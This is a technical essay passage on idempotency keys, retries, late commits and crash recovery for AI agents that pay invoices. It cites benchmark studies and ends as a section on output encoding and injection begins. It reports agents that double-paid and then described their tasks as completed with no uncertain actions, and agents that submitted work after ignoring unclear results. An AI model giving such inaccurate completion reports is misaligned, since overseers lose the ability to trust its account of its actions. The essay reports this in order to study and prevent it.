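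Retrying an idempotent operation can still overwrite a change that someone else made between the two attempts. Suppose the agent sets INV-2071 to "paid" and gets a timeout, although the change went through. A clerk then finds that the goods are faulty and sets the invoice to "disputed". When the agent retries, it sets the invoice back to "paid". Jurkovikj describes the same kind of accident in a draft standard for agents that edit web content, where an agent works from an outdated copy of a record and overwrites a person's newer edit.

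A conditional write prevents a retry from overwriting a later edit. *HTTP/1.1 Conditional Requests* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) defines a conditional request as one with a precondition that the server tests before acting. If an invoice record is at version 7, the agent asks the server to set it to "paid" only if it is at version 7. The server makes the change and moves the record to version 8. A retry that still specifies version 7 then fails, and so does a copy of the original request that arrives an hour late. The refusal doesn't show whether the harness's own earlier attempt or a clerk's edit changed the version, so the harness has to read the record before doing anything else.

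### The idempotency-key protocol

For the transfer, the bank's service has to detect a repeated request. Two requests for 4,200 euros to S-118 might be one payment and its retry or two instalments, and only the client has the information to tell which. The client sends the same idempotency key with both requests if they are for one payment, and different keys if they are for two.

```text
POST /payments
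Idempotency-Key: 8e03978e-40d5-43e8-bc93-6894a57f9324

{"supplier": "S-118", "invoice": "INV-2071",
 "amount": 4200, "currency": "EUR"}
```

Stripe, a payments company, documents its version of the protocol in detail in *Idempotent requests* and *Advanced error handling*. If the bank followed those rules for version 1 of Stripe's interface, the payment would go as follows.

1. The harness generates a key, stores it and sends it with the payment. The service has no record of the key, so it makes the payment and saves the status code and body of its response under the key.
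2. The response gets lost, and the harness sends the same request with the same key. The service returns the saved response without paying again, and adds a header, `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, to mark it as a copy.
3. If the harness reuses the key with a different amount or payee, the service finds that the parameters do not match the original request and returns an error.
4. If the repeat arrives while the service is still working on the original, the service returns status 409, meaning a conflict. The harness should wait and resend with the same key, because a new key could start a second payment.
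5. The service keeps the key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it. After that, the same key and the same request would produce a new payment.

The mismatch error in step 3 is useful with agents because a model often changes its arguments when it retries. Suppose a model requests a payment of 42,000 euros instead of 4,200, the request times out, and the model corrects the amount when it retries. The service rejects the corrected request if it reuses the old key, but if it has a new key, both payments may go through and the supplier may receive 46,200 euros. Stripe tells developers to confirm that the original request did not succeed and is not still running before they send a corrected one under a new key.

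In version 1 of Stripe's API, a payment may or may not have gone through after a response with status 500. The service saves that response like any other, so every repeat returns the same 500, even if Stripe's engineers later repair the payment. Because resending doesn't show whether the payment went through, the harness has to look up the payment or wait for one of the notifications that Stripe sends about new objects. Version 2 carries out the failed work again and returns an updated response, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*. Ratepay, another payment service, also runs the call again after a server error. A developer therefore cannot use one retry rule for every service that accepts an `Idempotency-Key` header.

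The services also keep keys for different lengths of time. Stripe guarantees 24 hours in version 1 of its interface and accepts repeats for 30 days in version 2, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. An agent that stops on a Friday evening and resumes on Monday would exceed Stripe's version 1 guarantee, and one that waits over lunch for a clerk's approval would exceed Chargebee's window. Stripe advises against resending an unresolved request after the window, with either the old key or a new one, so someone has to find out what happened to the original request first.

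The hard part on the server is handling simultaneous copies of the same request. If the service checks for the key and records it in separate steps, two copies can both pass the check and both trigger a payment. The service has to check for the key and record it in one atomic step. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends a conditional write for this, so that two parallel retries cannot both create a record.

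AWS describes a store of keys that the company can run beside its agents. The software checks the store for an earlier result, carries out the operation if it finds none, and records the result. If the machine crashes after making the payment but before recording it, the store has no record of the payment and the next attempt pays again. AWS also recommends passing the key to any external service that accepts one. If the bank receives the key, it can recognise the repeated request without paying twice. The bank avoids the same problem on its own side by saving the key and the payment in a single database transaction, so a crash leaves either both or neither.

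### What the MCP hints tell a harness

Agents that reach their tools through MCP have no standard place to put a key. In March, MarlzRana (2026) proposed a key field for tool calls in one of the protocol's software libraries. A contributor replied that the specification had no such field and that the project had deferred the question. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the July revision's changes and does not include such a field either. A tool can still accept a key as an ordinary argument, but the harness then has to treat that argument differently from the others.

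The July revision makes this gap more noticeable. If the connection breaks before the server has responded, the client has to resend the call as a new request with a new ID, so the server cannot use the ID to recognise the repeat. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server treats the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but this does not stop a payment already sent to the bank. Under the revision, when a server asks the user a question during a call, the client now answers by resending the original call with the answer attached. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that the server's own code determines whether this second call repeats the work.

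What MCP does offer is a set of four optional labels on each tool, which the specification calls hints. According to a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026), they indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive as opposed to merely adding something, whether a client can safely call it again with the same arguments, and whether it deals with the world outside. Plausible settings for the invoice agent would be:

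| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | true | – | – | true |
| `find_order` | true | – | – | false |
| `pay_invoice`, without a key | false | false | false | true |
| `update_supplier` | false | true | true | false |
| `post_note` | false | false | false | false |
| Any tool without hints | false | true | false | true |

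The last row shows the defaults, which are the worst-case values. The setting for `pay_invoice` is odd but defensible. A payment adds an entry and overwrites nothing, so a developer could honestly mark the tool as non-destructive. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would then make the payment without asking.

The post lists "Safe to retry on failure" as what `idempotentHint` makes possible. But the protocol does not check whether the hint is true, so a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and use it to delete files. The documentation for one of the official libraries, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, therefore warns that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from servers they do not trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information it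 could not trust. The reviewers compromised by calling everything a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

A server's label can also mislead a client by mistake. Suppose a developer marks `pay_invoice` as idempotent because the bank accepts keys, but the server generates a new key on every call. Two identical calls then reach the bank with different keys, and the bank pays both. A true-or-false label also can't express conditions such as "for 24 hours" or "only if you supply a key". The March post distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them, and recommends that the software carrying out the call enforce anything that has to be true. A company can at least test whether `pay_invoice` is idempotent by making the same call twice in a test account and counting the payments.

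### Why checking before a retry is not enough

If a tool takes no key, the harness can, as a precaution, check with the bank and resend the payment only if it did not go through. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper around tool calls that does this. Their check returns true, false or unknown, because a service's list of recent payments may be out of date. The check must also compare details. For an invoice record, it confirms that the row exists and that the invoice number and amount match, since an interrupted write can leave a row with fields missing.

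Mansoor and colleagues concede that without keys "a small window" remains in which duplicates can occur. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that the window need not be small, because a request can take effect after the caller has given up waiting for it (a late commit).

Suppose a payment request without a key times out. The request may have been lost, in which case the bank will never carry it out, or the bank may carry it out after a delay of *δ*. Now consider any rule for what the harness does next that depends only on what the harness can observe, and suppose the rule gets the supplier paid within some time *T* whenever the request was lost.

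1. If the request got lost, only a new request can pay the supplier. The rule must therefore lead the harness to resend within *T* of the timeout.
2. If the request is merely late, the bank's list shows no payment until the bank has made it and the list has caught up. Up to that moment, every query returns exactly what it would have returned if the request had got lost.
3. If *δ* is longer than *T*, the harness has therefore seen the same things in both worlds by the time it resends. It resends in both.
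4. The bank then carries out the late original as well, and the supplier receives 8,400 euros.

For example, a harness might check the list of payments after one, five and ten minutes, then resend the payment if it is still missing. If the original goes through after thirteen minutes, the harness pays twice. Extending the wait to an hour does not prevent this, because the original could be delayed by two hours. Li states the theorem for delays longer than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the lag of the list, but the argument also holds for shorter delays, because a list that lags by five minutes can hide a payment that the bank made four minutes ago.

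The result rests on four assumptions, and each suggests a way out.

- The payment has no key and is not idempotent in any other way.
- The bank's queries do not show requests that are still waiting, and the harness cannot cancel them. A bank that could report "pending" would let the harness tell the two worlds apart.
- The rule always completes the payment when the original got lost. A harness that gives up, or passes the case to someone who can see the bank's queue, avoids the duplicate but has not finished the task alone. Flipping a coin doesn't help, because a harness that resends in 30% of cases when the request got lost also resends in at least 30% of cases when it is sufficiently late.
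- Nobody has told the harness the longest possible delay. If the bank guarantees that no request takes effect more than five minutes after a timeout, and its list lags by at most two, the harness can wait seven minutes, check and then safely resend.

Li notes that few services document such a limit, so the difficulty is practical. In Li's tests, the leading models paid or posted twice in more than half of the late-commit runs, although most of them checked carefully.

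### What resending with the same key guarantees

Li also proves that keys remove the problem. If the service carries out at most one request per key and returns the original outcome for repeats, the harness can resend the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, and the payment happens exactly once. Every copy of the request, including the late original, carries the same key, so the service makes at most one payment. Because the harness keeps resending until the service acknowledges a payment, it also makes at least one.

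The argument also applies to redelivery, where the network delivers one request to the service twice without any error. The harness receives an ordinary success response, which doesn't trigger a read-back, so read-backs can't prevent the duplicate. An idempotency key can, but only if the harness attached it before sending the request.

The assumptions here are easier to meet than a known limit on delays, but real services do not meet all of them.

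- Every attempt carries the same key and the same parameters, starting with the first. Adding a key only to the retry does nothing about an original that had none.
- The service never carries out a key twice, even when two copies arrive together.
- The service remembers the key until the last copy has arrived. If a queue delivers a copy after the service has deleted the key, the bank pays again.
- The service eventually completes the payment and acknowledges it. Version 1 of Stripe's interface can fall short here, since a saved 500 response comes back however often the harness resends.
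- If the request covers a batch of payments and the service stops halfway, a repeat continues from where it stopped.

The server must keep the key for longer than any copy of the request can be delayed, so the guarantee still depends on a limit on delay. But the harness no longer has to wait for that limit to pass before it acts, and keeping the key for 24 hours is far longer than most timeouts require.

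*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns these results into a rule for a single retry decision. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the original attempt has ended without effect and cannot take effect later. A search that finds no payment does not prove that the original attempt has ended or that it cannot take effect later. The paper's scoring gives the following number of payments for each choice in the invoice example, once everything still in transit has arrived.

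| What the harness does after an empty search | The original failed | The original is still on its way | The original went through, but the search is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resends with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sends nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Resending a request with a new key does no harm if the original failed. Liu and colleagues still count it as an unjustified retry, because the harness could not determine whether the original had failed. This is the right standard for a payment system, since the harness would also resend when the original was only delayed, and the payment might then go through twice.

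### When the payment itself was wrong

An idempotency key lets a service recognize a repeated request, but not determine whether the request should have been made. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the key only prevents a retry from paying that supplier again. Such errors have to be corrected afterwards.

The simplest remedy is undo, which restores the earlier state. Railway, for example, allows deleted volumes to be restored within 48 hours. When nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may offset the effect. The usual example is a refund, which returns the money, but the payment and the refund both stay in the accounts, and the company went without its money in between. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

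A saga applies compensation to a job with several steps. The developer pairs each step with a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. Li cites several systems that bring compensation or database-style transactions to agents, including SagaLLM and Atomix. Another, AgentRewind, can return an agent's context and working files to an earlier point, but it treats calls to outside services as irreversible. A saga for the invoice agent might look like this.

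| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mark INV-2071 as approved | Set it back to open | A line in the log |
| Pay 4,200 euros to S-118 | Ask the supplier to return the money | The supplier may refuse, or take weeks |
| Email the supplier that the payment is on its way | Send a correction | The supplier has read the first email and may have shipped goods |
| Post a note that quotes the supplier's bank details | Delete the note | Everyone who opened the dashboard has seen them |

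Compensating actions travel over the same unreliable network as the steps they reverse, so each needs its own key. Otherwise, when the response to a refund is lost, the retry issues a second refund. A request that commits late can also cause a double payment. Suppose the payment times out, and the saga treats this as a failure and sets the invoice back to open. If the bank then carries out the original request, the next payment run pays the supplier again under a new key. The saga should have established whether the payment went through before it compensated for any step.

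No compensating action can undo the disclosure of information that someone has already read, in an email or elsewhere. A company can put the steps that disclose information at the end of the job, after the ones most likely to fail, and it can hold outgoing email for ten minutes so that a clerk can cancel it. Holding does not work for data that the agent displays immediately, such as the bank details on the dashboard, so the company has to prevent the agent from accessing that data beforehand.

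## How often agents repeat an action, and who should make the key

An idempotency key prevents a double payment only if every copy of the request carries the same key. Something has to create the key before the first attempt, keep it through timeouts and crashes, and attach it to every retry. The model could do this, since it already writes the rest of the call, or ordinary code could. Several 2026 experiments on what agents do after a failed call help settle the choice.

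### Li's LIMBO experiment

Li tested agents in LIMBO, an environment with six simulated services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. A typical task is to bill two or three customers for an invoice and then email the finance team. In most runs, LIMBO attaches one of twelve faults to one of the agent's writes, and every model meets the same fault at the same point. The agent can look up earlier actions, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator who can see which requests took effect. Afterwards, a program compares the effects recorded in the services' ledger with what the task required.

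The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models from five providers. Some runs used one of three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) instead of Li's minimal one. The table shows the share of runs in the main experiment that had a duplicate. Li left GPT-4.1 out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

| What the agent saw | What had happened | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
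|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The service acted, but its response got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error 500 | The service acted despite the error | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout | The service acted 90 seconds after the request (late commit) | 56% | 70–71% |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice (redelivery) | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the strong models usually look for the post or charge and resend only if they don't find it. This works well when the service has already acted, but if the service commits the action after the check, the model finds nothing and resends it.

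All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a lookup with a documented lag, and they waited for the length of that lag, starting from the error. Suppose the mail service sends a message 90 seconds after the request, and its Sent folder lags by two minutes. The message appears there 210 seconds after the request, so an agent that checks two minutes after the timeout finds nothing and sends it again.

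Redelivery gives the agent no error to react to, so the duplicate rate was almost the same for every model. The runs without a duplicate presumably involved writes that accepted a key or were already idempotent.

A better model thus helps with some faults but not others. When a lookup could show what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis explained. When a lookup couldn't show this, the model accounted for 8% and the service's rules for 81%. The choice of harness made very little difference, with duplicates in 26 to 30% of runs for each of the four tested.

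These rates may understate how often agents repeat actions in everyday use, because every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup can resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. A clerk would also seldom learn of a duplicate from the agent. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it listed no action as uncertain.

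### Lookups, automatic retries and keys

In LIMBO, the strongest models were, counterintuitively, least likely to duplicate a write when they couldn't check whether it had taken effect. When a write had taken effect but the agent received an error, these models duplicated it in 13% of runs without a lookup, compared with 28% with an up-to-date lookup and 31% with one that lagged. Without a lookup, they asked the operator, who knew the answer, in 87% of runs. When they had a lookup, they nearly always used it and trusted an empty result.

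A company can still let its agent use lookups. The 13% comes from a single endpoint, posts to the social network X, and from an operator who always tells the truth. Lookups also work well when only the response was lost. In that case, agents that checked an up-to-date list before resending produced duplicates in 0.8% of runs. The harness should accept the result when a search finds the payment, and send the case to a clerk when the search finds nothing and the payment has no key.

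Telling a model that its retries will be checked can lead to more duplicates. Li built a guard, a layer of code around the tools that checks for an earlier effect before allowing an identical retry. The guard also tells the model about this check. With the guard in place, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-commit runs instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The guard didn't prevent these duplicates because its check missed the same effects as the model's own check.

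Automatic retries did the most damage. Many client libraries resend a request after a timeout or server error without telling the program that called them. Li simulated this with up to three retries at growing intervals. Exactly-once success, the share of runs in which every required action happened and none happened twice, fell from 72% to 50%. If the service has acted but its response gets lost, the library repeats the write before the model sees an error and can check whether the first write succeeded. All four models in this comparison scored between 48% and 51% with automatic retries, compared with 59% to 79% without them, so a company gains almost nothing from a more careful model if it leaves this default on.

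A narrower rule, which allowed retries only after "too many requests" and "service unavailable" responses, left the results almost unchanged. In LIMBO, those responses always mean the service did not carry out the request. A company would have to confirm that the same is true of its bank.

Li then added an optional key to every write that wasn't already idempotent, described it in one sentence of the tool's documentation, and changed nothing else. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9% and redelivery duplicates from 74% to 7%. When a guard attached keys automatically, exactly-once success reached 99%.

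Long waits are a poor substitute for keys. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds plus the lookup's lag before checking succeeded in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that waited an hour succeeded in 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. With the same variable delays, runs in which the guard attached keys succeeded 94% of the time and took a minute and a half.

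The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents retried a late-commit write with the original key 432 times without producing a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding `-retry1`, and both led to duplicates. A few lines of code that store the key and attach it again would prevent these clerical errors.

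### Stray keys and missing retries

In RetryBench (October 2026), Liu and colleagues found a stranger weakness in models. They asked each model to make one decision about a request that had timed out, such as a request to create an issue in a code repository. In the prompt, they gave the request's original key and said that resending with it was safe and that an empty search result didn't prove the request had failed. In some versions, they added a line mentioning a second, unrelated key.

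GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 decisions without the extra line, and in 39 of 40 when the line described the stray key as an "Alternative key string". When the description was "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions, sent the stray key in 11, which risks a duplicate, and left the task unresolved in 19. With three new phrasings of each description, Luna reused the correct key in 113 of 120 decisions for the first and 27 of 120 for the second.

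Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly in all 40 decisions with every wording. The weakness may therefore be limited to small models, especially since Liu and colleagues had turned off reasoning. The test also has only four tasks. But an agent's input can easily contain another payment's key, in a log or an earlier tool result, and a company has no reason to let the model choose which key to use.

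*Verified Tool Calls*, by Mansoor and colleagues, reports a large benefit from checking before a retry. At the highest fault level, their wrapper cut duplicates from 72% to 20% in a task that activates a customer's account, and from 76% to 20% in one that records an invoice. However, the comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit because the other agent was instructed to retry failed calls without checking and to send no keys. Li rebuilt the wrapper and found almost no benefit for three strong models, which check anyway. In a separate test by Mansoor and colleagues, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that did both, with duplicates in about 20% of runs compared with 28%.

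Weaker agents may more often fail by doing nothing. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 open-weight models on twelve tasks that change something, such as making a booking or posting to a ledger. The first attempt at the change returned an unclear status, and it had taken effect in half of the runs.

| Status of the first attempt | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Clear | 70 of 180 |
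| Unclear, but the change had taken effect | 67 of 180 |
| Unclear, and the change had not taken effect | 14 of 180 |

Ignoring the unclear status does no harm when the change has gone through, which explains why the figures in the first two rows are similar. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the affected item nor successfully retried, and in 214 of those runs it still submitted its work. At most 17 of 157 runs in which the change had taken effect contained a duplicate. If the invoice agent ignored an unclear status when a payment had not gone through, the supplier would remain unpaid while the dashboard showed the invoice as done.

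Most of these models are far weaker than the ones in LIMBO, and three of the fifteen completed no task even when every status was clear. But the two best, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, also fell from completing 11 of 12 tasks to completing about half of their runs. An agent that never retries would score well on a benchmark that counts only duplicates.

Advice from ordinary code may reduce such omissions. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that recommended the next action after an unclear result. Two locally run models reached a provably safe completion in 30 of 58 runs with the advice and in 9 of 58 with only the evidence. The planner had a full list of possible outcomes and delays, which few companies could supply for their bank.

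Badly worded advice can have the opposite effect. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that feedback listing the unfinished steps lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral reminder. The feedback ended by telling the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. In 20 cases where the agent succeeded with the neutral reminder, the agent given this feedback made no further tool calls after hitting a rate limit, although waiting a few seconds would have been enough.

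### What simulations leave out, and reports from deployed agents

None of these tests measures how often faults occur. LIMBO's 56% applies only after a late commit, and nobody has published how many timeouts at real banks are late commits. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a month and one in a thousand commits late. At LIMBO's rate, it would make five or six double payments a month. If only one in a million commits late, it would make one about every 15 years.

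Simulated services also follow their documentation perfectly. Their lookups lag by exactly the stated time and their key stores never lose a record. When Li removed the statements about lag from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%, so duplicates would probably be more common with poorly documented services. Gupta used a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing code. However, software between the agents and GitLab blocked duplicate writes, so the study can't show how often agents attempt them.

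Reports from deployed systems confirm that agents repeat actions. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints about 12 agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build harnesses. CrewAI users reported resent emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges after retries. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that tools ran again when an agent resumed after a pause. A few complaints concern other problems, such as an undo function in Cursor that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

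In *At-least-once tool calls*, a developer on CrewAI's forum describes retries that caused "real duplicate side effects" before the team noticed them. *Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*, on Google's developer forum, describes a voice model making duplicate calls with no error beforehand, although the person who replied could not reproduce them. Such reports don't give the total number of actions, so they can't show how often duplicates occur. They also miss duplicates that nobody noticed, and LIMBO's misleading completion reports suggest these could be common.

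### When two requests are the same payment

The bank relies on the key to tell a retry from a second, equal instalment.

Malcolm Featonby, an AWS engineer, discusses the same problem in an article on safe retries, announced in AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2021). In a passage quoted on Hypothesis, a web annotation service, he points out that a customer who sends two identical requests for a virtual server may want two servers. Amazon therefore prefers the caller to supply an identifier that makes the intention clear. This works well when the caller is a fixed program that stores the identifier and reuses it when it retries. A model generates each call anew, so the company using the agent has to decide where the identifier comes from.

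Zheng and colleagues show how keys that the model makes up fail after a crash. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent invents a random reference number, and the bank pays. The agent then calls a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed response and crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from before the transfer. The agent invents a new reference number, so the bank pays Bob again.

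In a test with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank, all 10 restored runs paid twice, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The sample is small, but a stronger model would hardly help, because the old random number is no longer in the model's input after a restore. A model could instead build the key from the facts of the task, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in one LIMBO run when it used the key `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon`. The model might well write the same key again after a crash, but nothing guarantees that it will.

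**Keys from the tool-call ID.** Model interfaces give an ID to each tool call a model writes. The personal blog post *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends hashing this ID with the session, the tool's name and the arguments to make the key. The harness can then safely repeat a call after a network error. But if the model receives the timeout error and writes the call again, the new call has a new ID and therefore a new key.

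For agents, AWS recommends making the idempotency key by hashing the workflow ID, the type of task and the body of the request. A hash function turns any text into a short fixed-length value, and the same text always gives the same value. The key can therefore be recomputed after a crash even if nobody stored it, provided the new request is identical. But agents often change the request when they retry. If the model writes "Invoice INV-2071" in the payment's memo field on the first attempt and "Payment for INV-2071" on the retry, the hashes differ and the bank pays twice. Hashing only selected fields avoids this. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes company tools whose developers list the fields to hash. These tools treat a matching key within 24 hours as a duplicate.

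Two equal instalments cause the opposite error. Their hashes match, so the bank treats the second as a retry and never pays it. Developers often limit this error by including the time in the key.

### A key with a ten-minute bucket

Mansoor and colleagues compute a key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time bucket. They don't state how long a bucket lasts, so suppose it is ten minutes:

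*k* = hash(agent, action, contents, ⌊*t* / 600⌋)

Here *t* is the time in seconds, and the brackets mean rounding down. The number stays the same from 10:00:00 until 10:10:00, when it changes.

| Time | Request | Bucket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:09:50 | Pay S-118 4,200 euros for INV-2071 | 10:00–10:10 | The bank pays, and the response gets lost |
| 10:10:20 | The same payment again, after the timeout | 10:10–10:20 | New key, so the bank pays again |
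| 10:31:00 | First instalment of 4,200 euros for another invoice | 10:30–10:40 | The bank pays |
| 10:36:00 | Second instalment of 4,200 euros for that invoice | 10:30–10:40 | Same key, so the bank returns the earlier response and pays nothing |

If first attempts fall at random within a 10-minute bucket, a retry 30 seconds later crosses a boundary with probability 30/600, or 5%. A day-long bucket would reduce this to about 0.03%, but would merge all equal payments for the same invoice that day. No bucket length prevents both errors, because a shorter bucket separates more genuine payments but also separates more retries from their first attempts.

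The window boundary causes trouble only if the software recomputes the key. Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper computes the key once per call and reuses it when it retries, which is safe. A restart, or a model that writes the call again, would make the software recompute it. Another option is to start the window at the first request instead of at a fixed clock time. A library that AWS documents for Lambda lets developers set a period in which equal requests count as duplicates. A window that began at 10:09:50 would catch the retry at 10:10:20, but it would still treat the second instalment as a duplicate.

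### Keys from the workflow and from the invoice

A later post on the same blog (tianpan.co), *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself*, proposes building the key from the workflow ID, step number and tool name, without the arguments. A retry of step 4 then has the same key even if the model rewords the memo, and two instalments at different steps have different keys. An agent may still decide on the same action at two separate steps, which would give it two keys, so the post suggests asking for confirmation when a new call closely resembles a recent one.

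A key based on the step number also works only if the plan stays the same. An agent that restarts may read the emails in a different order, and its fourth step may become a payment to S-204 instead of S-118. A service that compares the parameters, as Stripe's does, would reject the request. A simpler key store would return the saved result for S-118, and the agent would treat S-204 as paid.

For accounts payable, the company's own records already contain better identifiers. Ordinary code can use them to build a key such as `pay/INV-2071/instalment-1`, taking the instalment number from the orders database. The table compares the options, assuming that the first payment went through and the bank still has that payment's key on record.

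| Source of the key | The model rewords the memo on a retry | The agent restarts from before the payment | Two equal instalments are due | The agent decides to pay one instalment at two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random value from the model | Pays once only if the model copies the key | Pays twice | Pays both | Pays twice |
| Tool-call ID | Pays twice | Pays twice | Pays both | Pays twice |
| Hash of all arguments | Pays twice | Pays once if the new call is identical | Pays only one | Pays once if the calls are identical |
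| Position in the workflow | Pays once | Pays once if the steps keep their order | Pays both | Pays twice |
| Invoice and instalment number | Pays once | Pays once | Pays both | Pays once |

If the bank refuses a payment because the account is short of money, it may return that saved refusal every time the harness resends the invoice key. The key therefore needs an attempt number, which the code must raise only after the bank confirms that the earlier attempt ended without a payment. A supplier who sends the same bill under two invoice numbers will still be paid twice. Since banks eventually delete keys, the company should also keep its own permanent record of instalments, with a database rule that allows only one record for each.

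Many actions, like an email the agent decides to write to an unhappy supplier, have no such identifier in the company's records. For these cases, Li suggests that the harness keep one key for each intended action and use it to replace whatever key the model supplies on a retry. The harness then needs a rule for recognising retries, such as the same recipient and subject within one task, and any such rule will sometimes be wrong. A rough rule is acceptable for supplier emails, where a duplicate does little harm, but not for payments.

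### Recovering from a crash

If a crash occurs after an agent makes a payment but before the payment is recorded, the agent may pay again when it restarts. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that recording the payment first doesn't help. A crash can then leave a record of a payment that never happened, and the supplier isn't paid.

Checkpoints don't stop an agent from paying a supplier twice, because restoring the agent's state doesn't reverse the first payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recovery systems and finds that a restored agent can repeat external actions unless the system has recorded which ones the agent has already sent.

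Durable execution is a more thorough method. The developer divides a program into steps, and the software saves the result of each completed step in a log. After a crash, the software runs the program again from the beginning, but takes the results of completed steps from the log instead of repeating those steps. The only uncertainty is whether a step that was under way when the crash happened took effect, and AWS's *Idempotency and retries* gives developers two ways to handle such a step.

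- An **at-least-once step**, the default, runs again after an interruption. It suits reads, upserts and calls that carry a key.
- An **at-most-once step** begins only after the software has confirmed that the log contains a record of its start. If the software later finds a start without a result, it reports an interruption and does not run the step again.

An at-most-once step can run once per attempt, so the developer also has to turn off retries. Even then, the payment never happens if the machine crashes after recording the start and before sending the request, so AWS overstates the guarantee when it writes that the step runs "exactly once".

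With a bank that accepts keys, the invoice agent can use an at-least-once step as follows.

1. The harness saves the model's `pay_invoice` call before acting on it.
2. Ordinary code creates the key in a separate step, and the software saves it.
3. The payment step sends the request with that key.
4. The bank pays, and the machine crashes before the software has saved the response.
5. Another machine runs the program again. It takes the model's call and the key from the log, finds no result for the payment step, and resends the request.
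6. The bank recognises the key and returns its original response without paying again.

AWS advises developers to create a random key inside a saved step. If the program creates the key anywhere else, it creates a different one when it runs again in point 5, and the bank pays twice. A key built from the invoice number avoids this mistake because the program computes the same value each time.

Saving the model's call is just as necessary, because durable execution assumes that a program with the same inputs takes the same path. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that the formal proof for one durable execution system, Durable Functions, covers only deterministic programs. A model can write a different call each time. Even at its most predictable setting, small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore proposes logging every model output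 and tool response, and deriving keys from the task's own transaction ID. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores earlier outputs and results from a log instead of generating them again.

A log isn't enough when someone rewinds the agent to make it act differently, as a clerk might if it chose the wrong supplier. Zheng and colleagues propose using a language model to compare each call made after a restore with the logged calls. If a call means the same as a logged one, the software returns the old response. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. The researchers have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be deceived. For payments, ordinary code can compare the invoice, amount and account directly.

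If the bank doesn't accept idempotency keys, the payment should run in an at-most-once step with retries turned off. If that step is interrupted, the payment may or may not have gone through, and the software should stop. *Agent libOS* follows this rule by blocking automatic replay when an action's outcome is unknown, until there is enough evidence of what happened. In accounts payable, a clerk can usually get that evidence by calling the bank.

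## Output encoding at each interpreter

An idempotency key lets the bank recognise a repeated payment, but it does not affect how the next program reads the text in a call. The invoice agent's text ends up in browsers, databases and sometimes command shells. These are all interpreters, programs that read text as instructions or structure, so a character that is ordinary in a supplier's name can be part of a command in one of them.

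Suppose supplier S-118 is registered as `D'Arcy & Fils <Lyon>`. If `post_note` copies this name into the dashboard's HTML without encoding it, the browser treats `<Lyon>` as an unknown tag and displays only "D'Arcy & Fils". If a supplier puts a script in its name, the same omission lets the script run in the finance team's browsers.

### When a value becomes an injection

The first formal definition of such attacks dates from 2006, when Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, looked at how programs build database queries. A typical program joins fixed pieces of text, which the developer wrote, with values from outside. For example, `find_order` might fill in this template:

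```text
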